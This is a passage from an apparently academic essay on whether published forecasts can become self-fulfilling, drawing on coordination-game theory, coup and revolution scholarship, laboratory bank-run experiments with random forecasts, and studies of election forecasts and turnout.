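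Officers whose estimates fall exactly at that point cannot tell whether their colleagues are more or less optimistic than they are, so they consider every share of joiners, from none to all, equally likely. If the coup needs 40% of officers, they put the chance of getting at least that many at 60%, which is just enough for them to join. The coup therefore succeeds if it needs less than 40% of the officers and fails if it needs more. If everyone had known the required share exactly, and known that everyone else knew it, the coup could have either succeeded or failed, whether it needed 20%, 40% or 80% of the officers.

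Bank runs are harder to analyse, because withdrawing becomes less attractive once the bank has run out of money. In the table, withdrawing pays 1.54 when six players do it but only 1 when all ten do. Goldstein and Pauzner showed that there can still be a single tipping point. This let them calculate the probability of a run, which they found rises as the bank promises more to people who withdraw early.

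A published forecast can bring back several outcomes, because officers no longer have to rely on separate estimates. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, note that a single outcome requires private information to be accurate enough relative to public information. In the coup example, if the errors are normally distributed, the condition is

σ_private ≤ √(2π) × σ²_public,

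where each σ is the standard deviation of an error. Suppose officers' own estimates of the required share typically miss by five percentage points. Once the typical error of a published estimate falls below about 14 points, some published figures will allow the coup either to succeed or to fail, depending on what officers expect of each other. A forecast nearly three times less accurate than the officers' own knowledge can therefore be precise enough.

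Market prices raise a further problem because they reflect traders' private information. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, add a financial market to a coordination game and find that when the noise is small, several outcomes are always possible. Better private information normally favours a single outcome, but here it also makes the public price more precise, which keeps several outcomes possible. This applies to a prediction market on coups only if people with inside knowledge trade in it and other officers watch the price.

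### Why a public figure outweighs its accuracy

Public figures carry extra weight even when only one outcome is possible, and Morris and Shin calculate how much. In their game, each player wants to be close to the truth and also close to what others choose. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching others. Let α and β be the precision of public and private information, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public figure a weight of α/(α + β). The players instead give it

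α / (α + (1 − *w*)β).

If the two kinds of information are equally precise and *w* is one half, the weight rises from 50% to 67%. The increase comes entirely from everyone knowing that everyone has seen the public figure. Everyone in the game acts rationally, but any error in the public figure pushes them all the same way.

Morris and Shin conclude that making a public figure more accurate can leave people worse off on average, because people then neglect good private information. Their formulas imply that this happens only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public figure. A central bank is unlikely to know that much less than traders do, but outside forecasters may well know that much less about an army than its colonels do. "Worse off" in this model means further from the truth, so the result does not show whether a more accurate coup forecast would prevent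 or provoke a coup.

Officers' better knowledge reduces the influence of a public forecast but need not eliminate it. Suppose their private information is nine times as precise as the forecast. An officer who cared only about accuracy would give the forecast a weight of 10%. But a mutineer's safety depends heavily on what others do, and if *w* is 0.9, the weight rises to about 53%.

### Hidden opposition and the size of crowds

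Depositors in models of bank runs at least know what they want and how many other depositors there are. Under a repressive government, people also hide what they want, because open opposition brings punishment and disapproval. In Kuran's theory of revolutions, each person has a threshold, the share of society that must openly oppose the regime before that person will too.

In a hypothetical group of ten people, one will protest no matter what. The other nine will join once 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the group are protesting, respectively. The lone protester makes up 10%, so nobody joins. If a small grievance lowers one person's threshold from 20% to 10%, that person joins. The share rises to 20%, which brings in the next person, and the movement grows until nine of the ten are protesting. In a second group, identical except that the third person needs 30% instead of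 20%, the same grievance would produce only two protesters. Before the grievance, each group would have had one protester, and neither an observer nor the members could have told which group was close to revolution.

A credible forecast could have the same effect as the grievance. If it leads the first group to expect a 20% turnout, three people will come out, which is enough to start the cascade even though nobody's opinion of the regime has changed. The forecast would help bring about the protest it predicted, but turnout would be far higher than 20%.

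Kuran concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise people. He published the argument in April 1989, using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as examples, and several communist governments in Eastern Europe fell before the end of the year. Those events fit the theory, but thresholds cannot be observed beforehand, so it is easy to choose thresholds that explain a revolution afterwards. People also have reason to exaggerate their earlier opposition once the regime has gone. Kuran said that a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, would refute his claim.

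The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig that helped bring down the East German government. In Kuran's theory, a larger crowd makes protest safer, but Lohmann emphasised what people learn from the crowd. Each citizen has some private experience of how bad the government is, and the size of a protest helps people judge how widely others share that experience. They learn little from a march by committed activists, who would march anyway, and much more from one that attracts ordinary people with something to lose. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces held back, and larger crowds came in the following weeks.

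If people judge a protest's turnout against what they expected, a forecast can change what they conclude from it. A turnout of 70,000 suggests that opposition is far wider than people thought if the forecast was 20,000, but looks like a failure if the forecast was 150,000. A high forecast could therefore draw more people to a march and still make it less damaging to the government.

Protests can also combine strategic complements with strategic substitutes. People may care most about safety in numbers when they expect a small crowd, and be most tempted to free-ride by leaving the marching to others when they expect a large one. Turnout then rises with the expected size of the crowd up to some point and falls beyond it, so a forecast above that point reduces turnout. Researchers cannot locate the point from theory and need field experiments with real protesters to find it. Mutineers have less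 chance to free-ride, because officers who do nothing when a coup begins may have to justify their inaction to whichever side wins.

### What officers expect of other officers

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with people involved in coup attempts in Ghana, argues that during a coup most officers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side. They therefore try to work out what the rest of the army will do. Plotters seize the radio station early and announce that they already control the country. If officers believe this, they stop resisting, and the plotters gain the control they claimed to have. Singh rejects the familiar ideas that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or that it resembles an election, with officers backing the side they prefer.

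The broadcast is a self-fulfilling forecast made by the plotters, and it is much more powerful than a research group's estimate. Holding the station is evidence that the plotters are winning, and garrisons across the country hear the message at the same time and have only hours to choose a side. A forecast that puts the chance of a coup in the next month at 40% doesn't specify a leader or a day. Depositors can act on that kind of forecast whenever they like, but an officer who mutinies two days before the others planned to move is alone. If Singh is right, a forecast is more likely to help plotters recruit than to decide whether their coup succeeds.

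A government can fight back, whereas the simple bank-run game has no defender. *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack* (Mitkov, 2025) adds a defender to a game in which attackers use a random signal to decide when to strike. The defender cannot see the signal but knows how likely an attack is and prepares accordingly.

Suppose, for example, that a mutiny needs half the officers to succeed, and that each participant loses 0.3 whether or not it does. Success is worth 1 to each participant if the government is unprepared, but only 1 − *q* if the government expects an attack with probability *q* and takes precautions. When all the officers see exactly the same signal, the probability of an attack can be anything from 0% to 70%. Above 70%, success would be worth less than the 0.3 each participant loses.

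The range disappears if each officer reads the signal with a tiny personal error and officers still act on it. As in a global game, an officer on the borderline considers every share of joiners equally likely, so the chance that at least half will join is 50%. The borderline is where half the prize, ½(1 − *q*), equals the cost of 0.3, which gives a probability *q* of 40%. Raising the cost to 0.35 lowers the probability to 30%. Stronger deterrence reduces the risk gradually here, whereas in a global game a slight change can turn certain failure into certain success.

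Unlike Mitkov's signal, a coup forecast on the evening news also reaches the president. If officers planned to strike whenever the published probability passed 50%, the government would know when to expect them. In the example, its precautions would reduce the prize to zero, and no officer would give up 0.3 to take part. A public forecast can coordinate a mutiny only if the government disbelieves it or cannot prepare in time, so plotters would do better with a signal that only the army understands.

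Banks have stronger defences against panic. Diamond and Dybvig show that a bank can prevent runs by threatening to suspend withdrawals after a certain number, provided it knows how many depositors really need their money. Government deposit insurance works even when the bank does not know this. Under either policy, depositors who do not really need their money do best to wait, whatever others do. A president can do something similar to suspension by confining troops to barracks. Insurance is harder to imitate, because a government that has fallen can do little to keep its promise to protect loyal officers.

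In a numerical example in *Anticipated Banking Panics* (Gertler, Kiyotaki and Prestipino, 2016), a 4% fall in productivity raises the chance of a bank run from 0.25% to 3.5% per quarter. Even if no run happens, deposits shrink by about 12%, partly because people fear one. Capital flight after a coup forecast could do similar damage even if no officer reacted. Depositors and foreign investors know less about the army than officers do, so the forecast may affect them more.

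### Why self-fulfilling crises are hard to predict

Gandrud and Pepinsky (2015), in *Predicting Self-Fulfilling Financial Crises*, use a coordination game to explain why financial crises surprise people. Each investor knows how much risk they can tolerate, but not how much the others can. A crisis occurs when they all sell an asset that each would rather have kept if the others had kept it too. Pepinsky (2015) explains in *Another Reason why Predicting Financial Crises is Hard* that the model predicts that the better economic conditions are today, the less anyone knows about the chance of a crisis later. He reports that data on financial crises support this prediction, and suggests that regulators use stress tests to find out how well investors could withstand a shock.

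The reasoning applies to an army that is equally likely to be loyal or wavering. Suppose a loyal army never attempts a coup, while a wavering one does so with probability 80% in a bad year and 5% in a good year. If a bad year passes quietly, the chance that the army is wavering falls from 50% to 17%. After a quiet good year, it is still 49%. If the next year is bad, the risk of a coup is about 13% after the quiet bad year and 39% after the quiet good one. Forecasters learn almost nothing from the quiet good year because even a wavering army would probably have stayed in barracks.

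Part of this argument also applies to coups, since calm under easy conditions is weak evidence of loyalty in any institution. But a bad year that passes quietly is weaker evidence about an army than about investors, because the government may have arrested the plotters before anyone outside heard of them. Promotions and purges can then replace the officers who served through that year. Coups are also hard to predict because plotters keep their plans secret, so forecasters would miss many of them even if no officer cared what the others expected.

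Self-fulfilling crises can also be partly predictable. Gertler and colleagues calculate the chance of a bank run by multiplying the chance that banks will be weak enough for a run to sustain itself by the chance that something then sets one off. Forecasters can estimate the first number from economic data even if the second is a matter of luck. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, found that after three years of rapid growth in credit and asset prices, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with 7% in normal times. Credit and asset prices usually grow fast when the economy looks healthy, so this finding suggests that forecasters can learn more about future crises from good times than Gandrud and Pepinsky's model implies.

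For coups, the equivalent would be identifying countries where a mutiny could succeed if officers expected it to, without claiming to know when they will expect it. Publishing such an assessment could change the chance that they will, by giving them a signal to act on. It would also work as a mild stress test, because if no mutiny followed a widely read warning, officers would learn that their colleagues had not acted.

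## Laboratory bank runs set off by random forecasts

Laboratory experiments can test Diamond and Dybvig's idea that sunspots can start bank runs, because the experimenter can make the forecast uninformative. Before each round, all the players see the same prediction of how many of them will withdraw, and they know that it is random. If they withdraw more often after a high forecast than after a low one, the forecast must have changed what they expected of each other, since it contained no information about the bank.

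Arifovic and Jiang ran an experiment of this kind at Chapman University in California and reported it in a 2014 working paper and a 2019 journal article, *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*. Groups of ten played 50 paid rounds of the withdrawal game, in which everyone receives 2 if all wait and 1 if all withdraw. In one version, waiting and withdrawing paid the same when three players withdrew. Players in this version saw a forecast either that "3 or more people will choose to withdraw" or that three or fewer would. Those who believed the high forecast did best to withdraw, and those who believed the low one did best to wait. Players read in the instructions that the forecasts were random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did how many would withdraw.

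In six practice rounds, Arifovic and Jiang fixed the number of withdrawals shown on the screen so that every forecast came true. They did this because earlier experiments had suggested that people follow a meaningless signal only after seeing it coincide with outcomes. When the paid rounds began, players therefore knew the forecasts were random but had just seen six in a row come true.

Players earned more by waiting than by withdrawing only if enough of them waited. The game had three versions, each with a different minimum number of waiting players, and six groups played each version.

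| Share who must wait | Average withdrawals after a low forecast | Average withdrawals after a high forecast | Groups that followed the forecasts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 8.4 | 4 of 6 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 8.8 | 0 of 6 |

The forecasts made little difference where the right choice seemed obvious. When only 20% had to wait, almost everyone did, and players withdrew after 3% of high forecasts. When 90% had to wait, most people withdrew whatever the forecast. In the middle version, players could not easily guess what the others would do, and four groups switched between waiting and withdrawing as the forecasts changed, for all 50 rounds. Their banks ran out of money in 71% to 86% of the rounds with a high forecast and almost never in other rounds.

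The other two groups in the middle version also followed the forecasts at first. But during two spells of low forecasts, too few players went back to waiting, so those forecasts proved wrong. After 20 to 26 rounds, both groups stopped responding to the forecasts and kept withdrawing. A forecast based on no information seems to keep influencing people only while their reactions make it true.

These results compare high forecasts with low ones, so they don't show what would have happened without forecasts. In an earlier experiment without forecasts, Arifovic, Jiang and Yiping Xu had found that games of medium difficulty could end in very different ways. High forecasts caused runs in a group that would otherwise have waited. But a group that would otherwise have run in every round gained from following the forecasts, because 44% of them were low and so prevented runs.

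### Groups of more than 80

Real banks have many more than ten depositors. *Ten Isn't Large!* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people. Some played in groups of ten and others in groups of 78 to 90. In the riskier game, waiting paid better only if more than 70% of players waited, as in the middle version of the earlier experiment. In the safer game, the threshold was 50%. The forecasts were again random. In the "persistent" sequence, each forecast had an 80% chance of repeating the one before, as in the earlier experiment. In the other sequence, that chance was 50%. Players first practised against robots, most of which followed the forecasts.

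In every group Arifovic and colleagues studied, at least 80% of members kept to one pattern in the last ten rounds, which was the researchers' threshold for counting a group as settled.

| Game and forecasts | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier, coin-flip forecasts | 3 withdrew, 2 followed the forecasts, 1 waited | 4 withdrew |
| Riskier, persistent forecasts | 2 withdrew, 4 waited | 4 withdrew |
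| Safer, persistent forecasts | 6 waited | 4 waited |

No large group settled on following the forecasts. In the riskier game, all eight large groups ended in a run, seven of them within the first few rounds. The eighth followed the forecasts for more than 30 rounds, until too few players went back to waiting after a low forecast. Game theorists use several criteria to predict which of several self-sustaining outcomes players will choose. Under each criterion that Arifovic and colleagues checked, the predicted outcome was the same for 10 players as for 100.

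The small groups also give reason for caution about the earlier result. Six of them played the riskier game with persistent forecasts, which nearly repeated the middle version of Arifovic and Jiang's experiment. None of the six was still following the forecasts at the end, compared with four of six in Arifovic and Jiang's experiment. If groups in both studies were equally likely to follow, chance would produce a gap that wide about 6% of the time. The two studies also differed in their practice rounds and participants. Across both studies, six of the 18 groups of ten that played this game followed random forecasts to the end.

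Forecasts did affect large groups at the start. In the first paid round of the riskier game, the coin-flip sequence happened to begin with a high forecast and the persistent one with a low forecast. In the large groups, 64% of players withdrew after the high forecast and 31% after the low one. In the small groups, the figures were 68% and 23%. When the coin-flip forecast changed in the next round, about 40% of players in groups of both sizes switched their choice with it. By its second change, players had begun to rely on what their group had done before, and only 25% in small groups and 16% in large ones switched with the forecast.

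The first round, before players had seen one another choose, may be the part of the experiment most relevant to coups, because officers do not get 50 chances to learn how their colleagues respond to a forecast. But the players had just practised with robots that mostly followed the forecasts, which probably made them more willing to follow the forecast in the first round.

### Why large groups ran

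Arifovic and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between small and large groups but don't choose between them. One is that people find a large crowd harder to predict and so prefer the safe option. In a questionnaire after the riskier game, 16% to 22% of players in large groups described withdrawing at first because it was safer, while almost nobody in small groups did. The other explanation is that each person's choice has more effect in a small group. A player in a group of ten who goes back to waiting lowers the withdrawal rate by ten percentage points, which can make waiting worthwhile again and encourage others to follow. In a group of 80, the same decision lowers the rate by just over one point.

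Arifovic and colleagues simulated players who learn from past rounds and take account of their own effect on the result. In the riskier game, 64% of the simulated groups of ten ended in a run, compared with 96% of groups of 100. The simulation shows that the second explanation could work, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the team had been looking for a model that produced a difference between small and large groups. Their learning model still produced none when Arifovic presented the experiment in 2019, in *Are sunspots effective in a big crowd?*

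Applying these results to a coup requires care, because the safe choice is different. Depositors protect themselves by withdrawing their money, which produces the crisis, whereas officers who hear talk of a mutiny are usually safer staying in barracks, which prevents one. If large groups tend to choose safety, a forecast would be unlikely to draw a whole army into a coup, but it might still sway ten plotters. Once a coup seems to be winning, though, joining it may be the safe choice.

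### Clear wording and visible behaviour

A random forecast can coordinate people only if they agree on which action it signals. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, provided the first direct evidence that meaningless announcements can move a market. Their experimental markets could settle at either a high or a low price. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *The Power of Sunspots*, report that announcing a "high" or "low" forecast could determine the price after a training phase had linked each word to a price. Announcements of "sunshine" or "rain", without that training, had no such effect. Because the wording and the training changed together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

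The effect also depended on what else traders could see. In a call market, where they submitted orders without seeing anyone else's and all trades took place at one price, the announcements always worked. In a double auction, where traders could see bids and offers as they arrived, the announcements worked in only four of nine cases. A forecast of unrest may similarly have less effect once protests begin and people can see how many others have joined.

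Fehr and colleagues showed that players need no training to follow a random signal if its meaning is plain enough. In their game, two players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their choices were. Any shared number paid equally well, but 50 was the safest because it limited the loss if the other player chose something else. When both players saw the same random signal of either 0 or 100, they learned to choose that number almost every time. When each saw only a private signal, they usually chose 50, although private signals that nearly always agreed drew some players away from it. This supports the idea that a coup forecast on the evening news has more influence than the same forecast given in separate briefings. It also suggests that many similar private briefings could have some of the same effect.

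A plainly worded announcement is not enough to sway a group when one choice is clearly better. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Beugnot and others in which three players each chose "work" or "strike" and a random announcement named one of the two. Players earned the most when all of them chose "work", which was also the safer choice, and groups moved towards it whatever the announcement.

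A coup forecast is much less clear than any of these signals. If "Three or more people will withdraw" is true, a player's best choice is obvious. But an officer can't work out from a 40% chance of a coup how many colleagues would join, or whether that would be enough.

### Panic after a real withdrawal

People can also panic when they have good reason to stay calm. In *Panic bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2017) tested 156 people in a game with three depositors. One of the three needed money urgently and had to withdraw. The other two could withdraw, usually for 50 units, or wait. Waiting paid 70 each if both waited, and 30 to one who waited alone. The three depositors decided in turn and could see earlier choices, but not whether an earlier withdrawal had been forced.

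If both free depositors reason carefully, this game has no coordination problem. The last depositor in line always does better by waiting, because even after two withdrawals waiting pays 30 and withdrawing pays 20. A free depositor who goes first can therefore wait safely. So if the first depositor withdraws, it must be the one forced to withdraw, and the second should wait.

Among participants who decided second, 57.7% chose to withdraw after seeing a withdrawal, compared with 5.1% after seeing someone wait. Kiss and colleagues asked 84 participants about the first depositor's withdrawal, and only 35% thought it was more likely forced than voluntary. Based on participants' actual choices, about 73% of first withdrawals would have been forced, so a second depositor who saw one would have earned about 57 units on average by waiting, compared with 50 by withdrawing. Participants who disliked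 losses more were more likely to withdraw.

This experiment contained no forecast, so it bears on a later stage of a crisis, when people can see others act. If officers misread events in the same way, they could mistake a routine troop movement for the start of a mutiny, and a recent coup forecast might make that mistake more likely. In *Preventing (panic) bank runs*, Kiss and colleagues reduced the number of runs by letting depositors move money into an account that paid less but was safe even in a run. Officers seldom have such a middle option, although some may be able to report sick or take leave.

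### Low stakes and empty forecasts

The players in these experiments had little to lose. In Arifovic and Jiang's game, each player earned 20 cents in a round if everyone waited and 10 cents if everyone withdrew. Players were also anonymous and could not talk to each other, whereas officers have often served together for years and can sound each other out. The experiments cannot show whether higher stakes would make officers ignore a forecast they know is uninformative or search harder for any clue to what others will do.

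Real forecasters also have information and reputations. Arifovic and Jiang expect informative announcements, too, to influence people most under uncertainty, but they did not test this.

*Should regulators always be transparent?* (Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test with real information, though the information was about a bank's finances rather than how many people would withdraw. It compared full disclosure with none. Disclosure made runs less likely when the bank was insolvent on average, and more likely when it was solvent on average. A plausible reason is that depositors with no information judge a bank by the average, so disclosure protects the few sound banks from runs where most are weak, and sets off runs on the few weak banks where most are sound. If coup forecasts work similarly, publishing them would most protect stable governments in regions where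 people expect coups, and most endanger fragile governments in regions where people do not.

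## Survey and voting-game experiments on election forecasts

A depositor who expects others to withdraw has more reason to do the same, but a voter who expects a landslide has less reason to vote. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, building on work by Anthony Downs, put the decision into a formula that political scientists call the calculus of voting. A person should vote if

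*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*.

*P* is pivotality, the voter's real or perceived chance of casting the deciding vote. *B* is what the voter would gain if the preferred candidate won. *D* is the satisfaction of voting itself, including the sense of having done a duty, and *C* is the burden of voting, such as an hour off work and the trip to the polling place. A forecast mainly affects *P*.

If a million people vote and forecasters expect a tie, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, one vote has about a 1 in 225,000 chance of deciding the result. If they instead expect one candidate to get 55%, with the same uncertainty, that candidate has about an 87% chance of winning, and the chance that one vote decides the result falls to about 1 in 420,000. For someone who would personally gain $1,000 from the right result, the expected benefit, *P* × *B*, falls from 0.4 cents to 0.2 cents, and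 neither amount is worth a trip to the polls. But if voters also care about how the result affects everyone else, and that makes *B* worth $1 million to them, *P* × *B* falls from about $4.40 to $2.40. A person for whom the trouble of voting outweighs the sense of duty by $3 would then vote in the close race but not in the other.

The chance that one vote decides the election, *P*, falls slowly at first as the favourite's chance of winning rises. If uncertainty about the vote share stays the same, *P* is 87% of its even-race value when the favourite has a 70% chance of winning, 54% when the chance is 87%, and 7% when it is 99%. Voters who understood this would react strongly only to forecasts close to certainty. A forecast can defeat itself only if it keeps a larger proportion of the favourite's supporters at home than of the opponent's, because equal proportional losses would not change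 the winner.

### A 55% vote share and an 87% chance of winning

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested whether the way a forecast expresses a lead affects what people expect. In a survey experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race between a well-qualified candidate who shared their views and a less qualified one who did not. They then saw a projection for the candidate they agreed with, which the researchers set at random between 45% and 55% of the vote. Some participants saw the vote share, some saw the corresponding chance of winning, which ran from 13% to 87%, and some saw both. At the top of the range, participants who saw only one of the two figures gave these average answers:

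| Forecast shown | Expected vote share | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide. They were also more certain who would win, by seven points on a 100-point scale across all the projections, and the difference was larger when their candidate was ahead.

Some participants mistook one number for the other. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within a point of that figure. Only 0.6% of those who saw the vote share gave an answer that close to the chance of winning, by coincidence. This mistake explains only part of the gap in the table. If 8.6% of people had answered 87% instead of 56.5%, the average would have risen by 2.6 points, but it rose by 8.1. Confusion in a looser sense was far more common, with 38% of all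 participants giving the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning, although that includes the 17% who answered 50% to both.

The hosts of a podcast at FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its win probabilities, objected that people had underestimated the favourite's chances in both formats, but by less when they saw the probability. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, Messing agreed but replied that the paper's title was about confusion, not accuracy. The table supports both sides. People who saw an 87% chance of winning overestimated the vote share by almost ten points and underestimated the chance of winning by 17. People who saw a 55% vote share got the vote share nearly right but underestimated the chance of winning by 27. Which mistake matters more for turnout depends on whether people stay at home because they expect a big margin or feel sure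 who will win.

The hosts also asked how 55% of the vote, with a margin of error of two points, could mean an 87% chance of winning. The code in Messing's reply shows that the margin was calculated from the error in an average of 20 surveys, and the chance of winning from the much larger spread among individual surveys. Taken literally, the two-point margin would imply a chance of winning above 99.9%. The total error in polls is often about twice the sampling error they report, but even a doubled margin would imply about 99%. The two forecasts are therefore consistent only if the true error is several times the margin shown. The mismatch probably had little effect on the results, because participants gave much the same answers whether or not they saw the margin.

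After the 2016 election, Messing reports, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari concluded that forecasters should give the traditional estimate and margin of error instead of "speculative win probabilities". The experiment also weakens the case for their proposal. Participants who saw a vote share did not expect a landslide, but they ignored the margin of error and thought a strong favourite was only slightly more likely to win than to lose.

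### Paying a dollar to vote

About 93% of participants in the survey said they would vote, whichever format they saw. They gave up nothing by saying so, so Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in one of two teams for each of five rounds, which produced 5,845 decisions. A player could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly improved the team's chances. Everyone on the winning team gained $2 and everyone on the losing team lost $2, whether or not they had voted. Before deciding, players saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning, which they believed came from a poll of the players. The researchers had drawn both numbers at random, ensuring only that they favoured the same team.

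Players voted less often as their team's forecast chance of winning moved away from 50%. A forecast 20 points from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The fall was similar whether a player's team was ahead or behind.

The projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting, but the results do not rule one out. Voting fell by an estimated 0.13 points for each point the projected vote share was from even, compared with 0.17 for each point the chance of winning was from even. The vote-share estimate was much less precise, partly because projected shares were never more than ten points from even. The results are compatible with a ten-point lead in vote share reducing turnout by almost five points or raising it by about two.

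By discouraging voting, a lopsided forecast moved players closer to the most profitable choice. Voting cost $1 and winning was worth $4 more than losing, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of being decisive. That is almost impossible in a sizable group, and most votes lost money. Real voters may have better reasons to vote, such as duty or concern for others, which the game largely left out.

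Players do not seem to have calculated the chance that their vote would decide the result. In a follow-up with 238 people, Westwood and colleagues told players that their group had between about 32 and about 512 members, and the stated size did not change the forecast's effect. In another, with 662 people in groups of 4 to 21, players again responded to the chance of winning but not to the size of the group. They may have considered only whether their vote could plausibly matter.

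The fall in voting did not depend on misreading the forecast. Voting fell about as much among players who were good with probabilities as among those who were not, and it still fell when the researchers excluded players who misremembered the numbers. The lower turnout in the game may therefore have little to do with the landslides that survey respondents mistakenly expected. If so, a clearer display would correct people's expectations without restoring turnout.

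### Whether forecasts cost Clinton votes

After losing the 2016 election, Hillary Clinton said that people had apologised to her for not voting because they thought she did not need their votes. Westwood and colleagues gathered evidence that forecasts might have contributed to this belief. Cable news mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day, more often on channels with liberal audiences, and the sites that published win probabilities also had left-leaning audiences. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, more than 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably, an unusually high share for a recent election. In the survey's data from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote than people who expected a close race, after allowing for the year, their party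 and whether they had voted before.

This is weak evidence that forecasts kept anyone from voting. Ordinary polls, the news or friends could have made Democrats confident. People who follow politics less closely may also be more likely both to guess that a race is lopsided and to skip voting. Messing says the work cannot establish whether forecasts were decisive in 2016.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect would have had to be larger than these survey figures imply to cost Clinton the election. Suppose that forecasts alone convinced 30% of Democrats that she would win easily, that those Democrats became 2.5 points less likely to vote, and that no Republican reacted. If Democrats were half of all voters and turnout was between 60% and 80%, Clinton would have lost votes equal to about 0.5% or 0.6% of the total. That is more than her 0.2% deficit in Michigan, but less than her deficits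 of 0.7% in Pennsylvania and 0.8% in Wisconsin, and winning Michigan alone would not have made her president. The assumptions also favor a large effect, since many Democrats would have been confident without any forecast.

The game produced larger effects, and Westwood and colleagues argue that effects that large could matter in close states. But players on both teams voted less, which by itself would leave the winner unchanged. So the argument depends on Democrats having seen more forecasts than Republicans, or believed them more.

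Another reason to doubt that forecasts often change who wins is that an accurate forecast of a close race is near 50% and has little effect on turnout. A forecast of a lopsided race may keep more people at home, but far more would have to stay home to change the result. A forecast is most likely to change the result when the race is close and the forecast is overconfident. In 2016, published forecasts gave Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning, and a forecaster who allowed too little for polling error could easily have ended up near the top of that range.

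### When people vote for the favourite

In other voting games, people have turned out more when their side was ahead. Marina Agranov and colleagues found in *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (2018) that participants in laboratory elections where voting was costly voted more often the larger they expected their side's advantage to be. Polls therefore tended to be self-fulfilling, raising turnout in the expected majority and producing more landslides, which is the opposite of what pivotality implies.

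*In Dice We Trust* by Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024) reports a similar pattern in three experiments with 498 people from American swing states. Participants chose a candidate and then, in each of ten simulated presidential elections, saw a forecast and decided whether to vote. In the first experiment, supporters of the Democratic candidate who saw the forecast as a dot chart voted about 9% of the time when their candidate had a 15% chance of winning, 65% of the time at 45%, and 97% of the time at 85%.

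The payoffs explain much of this. Voting cost one coin, worth ten cents. If the participant's candidate won, voters received five coins and abstainers received three. If the candidate lost, both lost two coins. With a chance *p* of winning, voting therefore earned an average of 7*p* − 3 coins and abstaining 5*p* − 2, so voting earned more on average whenever *p* was above 50%. In Westwood and colleagues' game, participants whose candidate won received the same amount whether or not they had voted.

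A real voter is closer to the second situation, because citizens live under the new government whether or not they voted for it. An officer deciding whether to join a coup is closer to the first, because successful plotters can promote those who joined them and may punish those who hesitated. So the finding that a lopsided forecast reduces participation in elections should not be extended to coups, where a forecast of probable success gives an ambitious officer more reason to join. The officer still has more at stake than the game's participants, who lost only one coin more by backing a loser than by abstaining.

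Forecasts might also change which candidate people choose. Bandwagon voting means supporting a party because it seems to be winning, and underdog voting means supporting one because it seems to be losing. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which polls affected voting in multi-party systems, but describe the overall evidence on behaviour as mixed. A voter who abandons a small party after a bad poll may also be trying to avoid wasting a vote rather than following the crowd.

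A small average effect on turnout could also conceal larger, opposite effects on particular groups. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed people forecasts of their own state's race for governor during the 2022 US midterm elections and asked how the forecast affected their intention to vote. In about 9% of answers, people said that seeing their candidate ahead might discourage voting, and in 7% they said it might encourage voting. For a candidate who was behind, the figures were 6% and 9% respectively. The most common answer, at 29%, was that they would vote regardless or decide on other grounds. The answers suggest that forecasts can have opposite effects, but people are not always good judges of what influences them.

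### Which formats people misread least

People seem to misread forecasts less when they see both the vote share and the chance of winning. In the days before the first round of the 2022 French presidential election, Barnfield and colleagues tested this with a real forecast published by The Economist. They showed 2,934 people in France the candidates' projected vote shares, their chances of reaching the second round, a verbal description of those chances, some combination of the three, or nothing.

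People tended to overestimate the candidates' vote shares. Seeing the projected shares lowered their average estimate of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost five points, while seeing only his chance of reaching the second round raised it by about as much. The two effects cancelled out when people saw both figures. Only the groups that saw both became significantly better at naming the two candidates who would advance. The verbal description made little difference.

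The American survey had similar but less encouraging results. When Westwood and colleagues showed participants both the vote share and the chance of winning, the share who gave the chance of winning as the vote share fell from 8.6% to 2.1%. But these participants still overestimated the margin, and they judged the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only that number.

Bauer, Klima and colleagues (2021), in *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur*, recommend that poll reports give the probabilities of events instead of party shares. That makes sense in a country such as Germany, where readers cannot tell from a party's share whether it will be in government. A coup forecast has no vote share to report, but its readers could still confuse probability with support and take a 40% chance of a coup to mean that 40% of the army supports one. That would be a serious misunderstanding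 for an officer wondering how many others would join.

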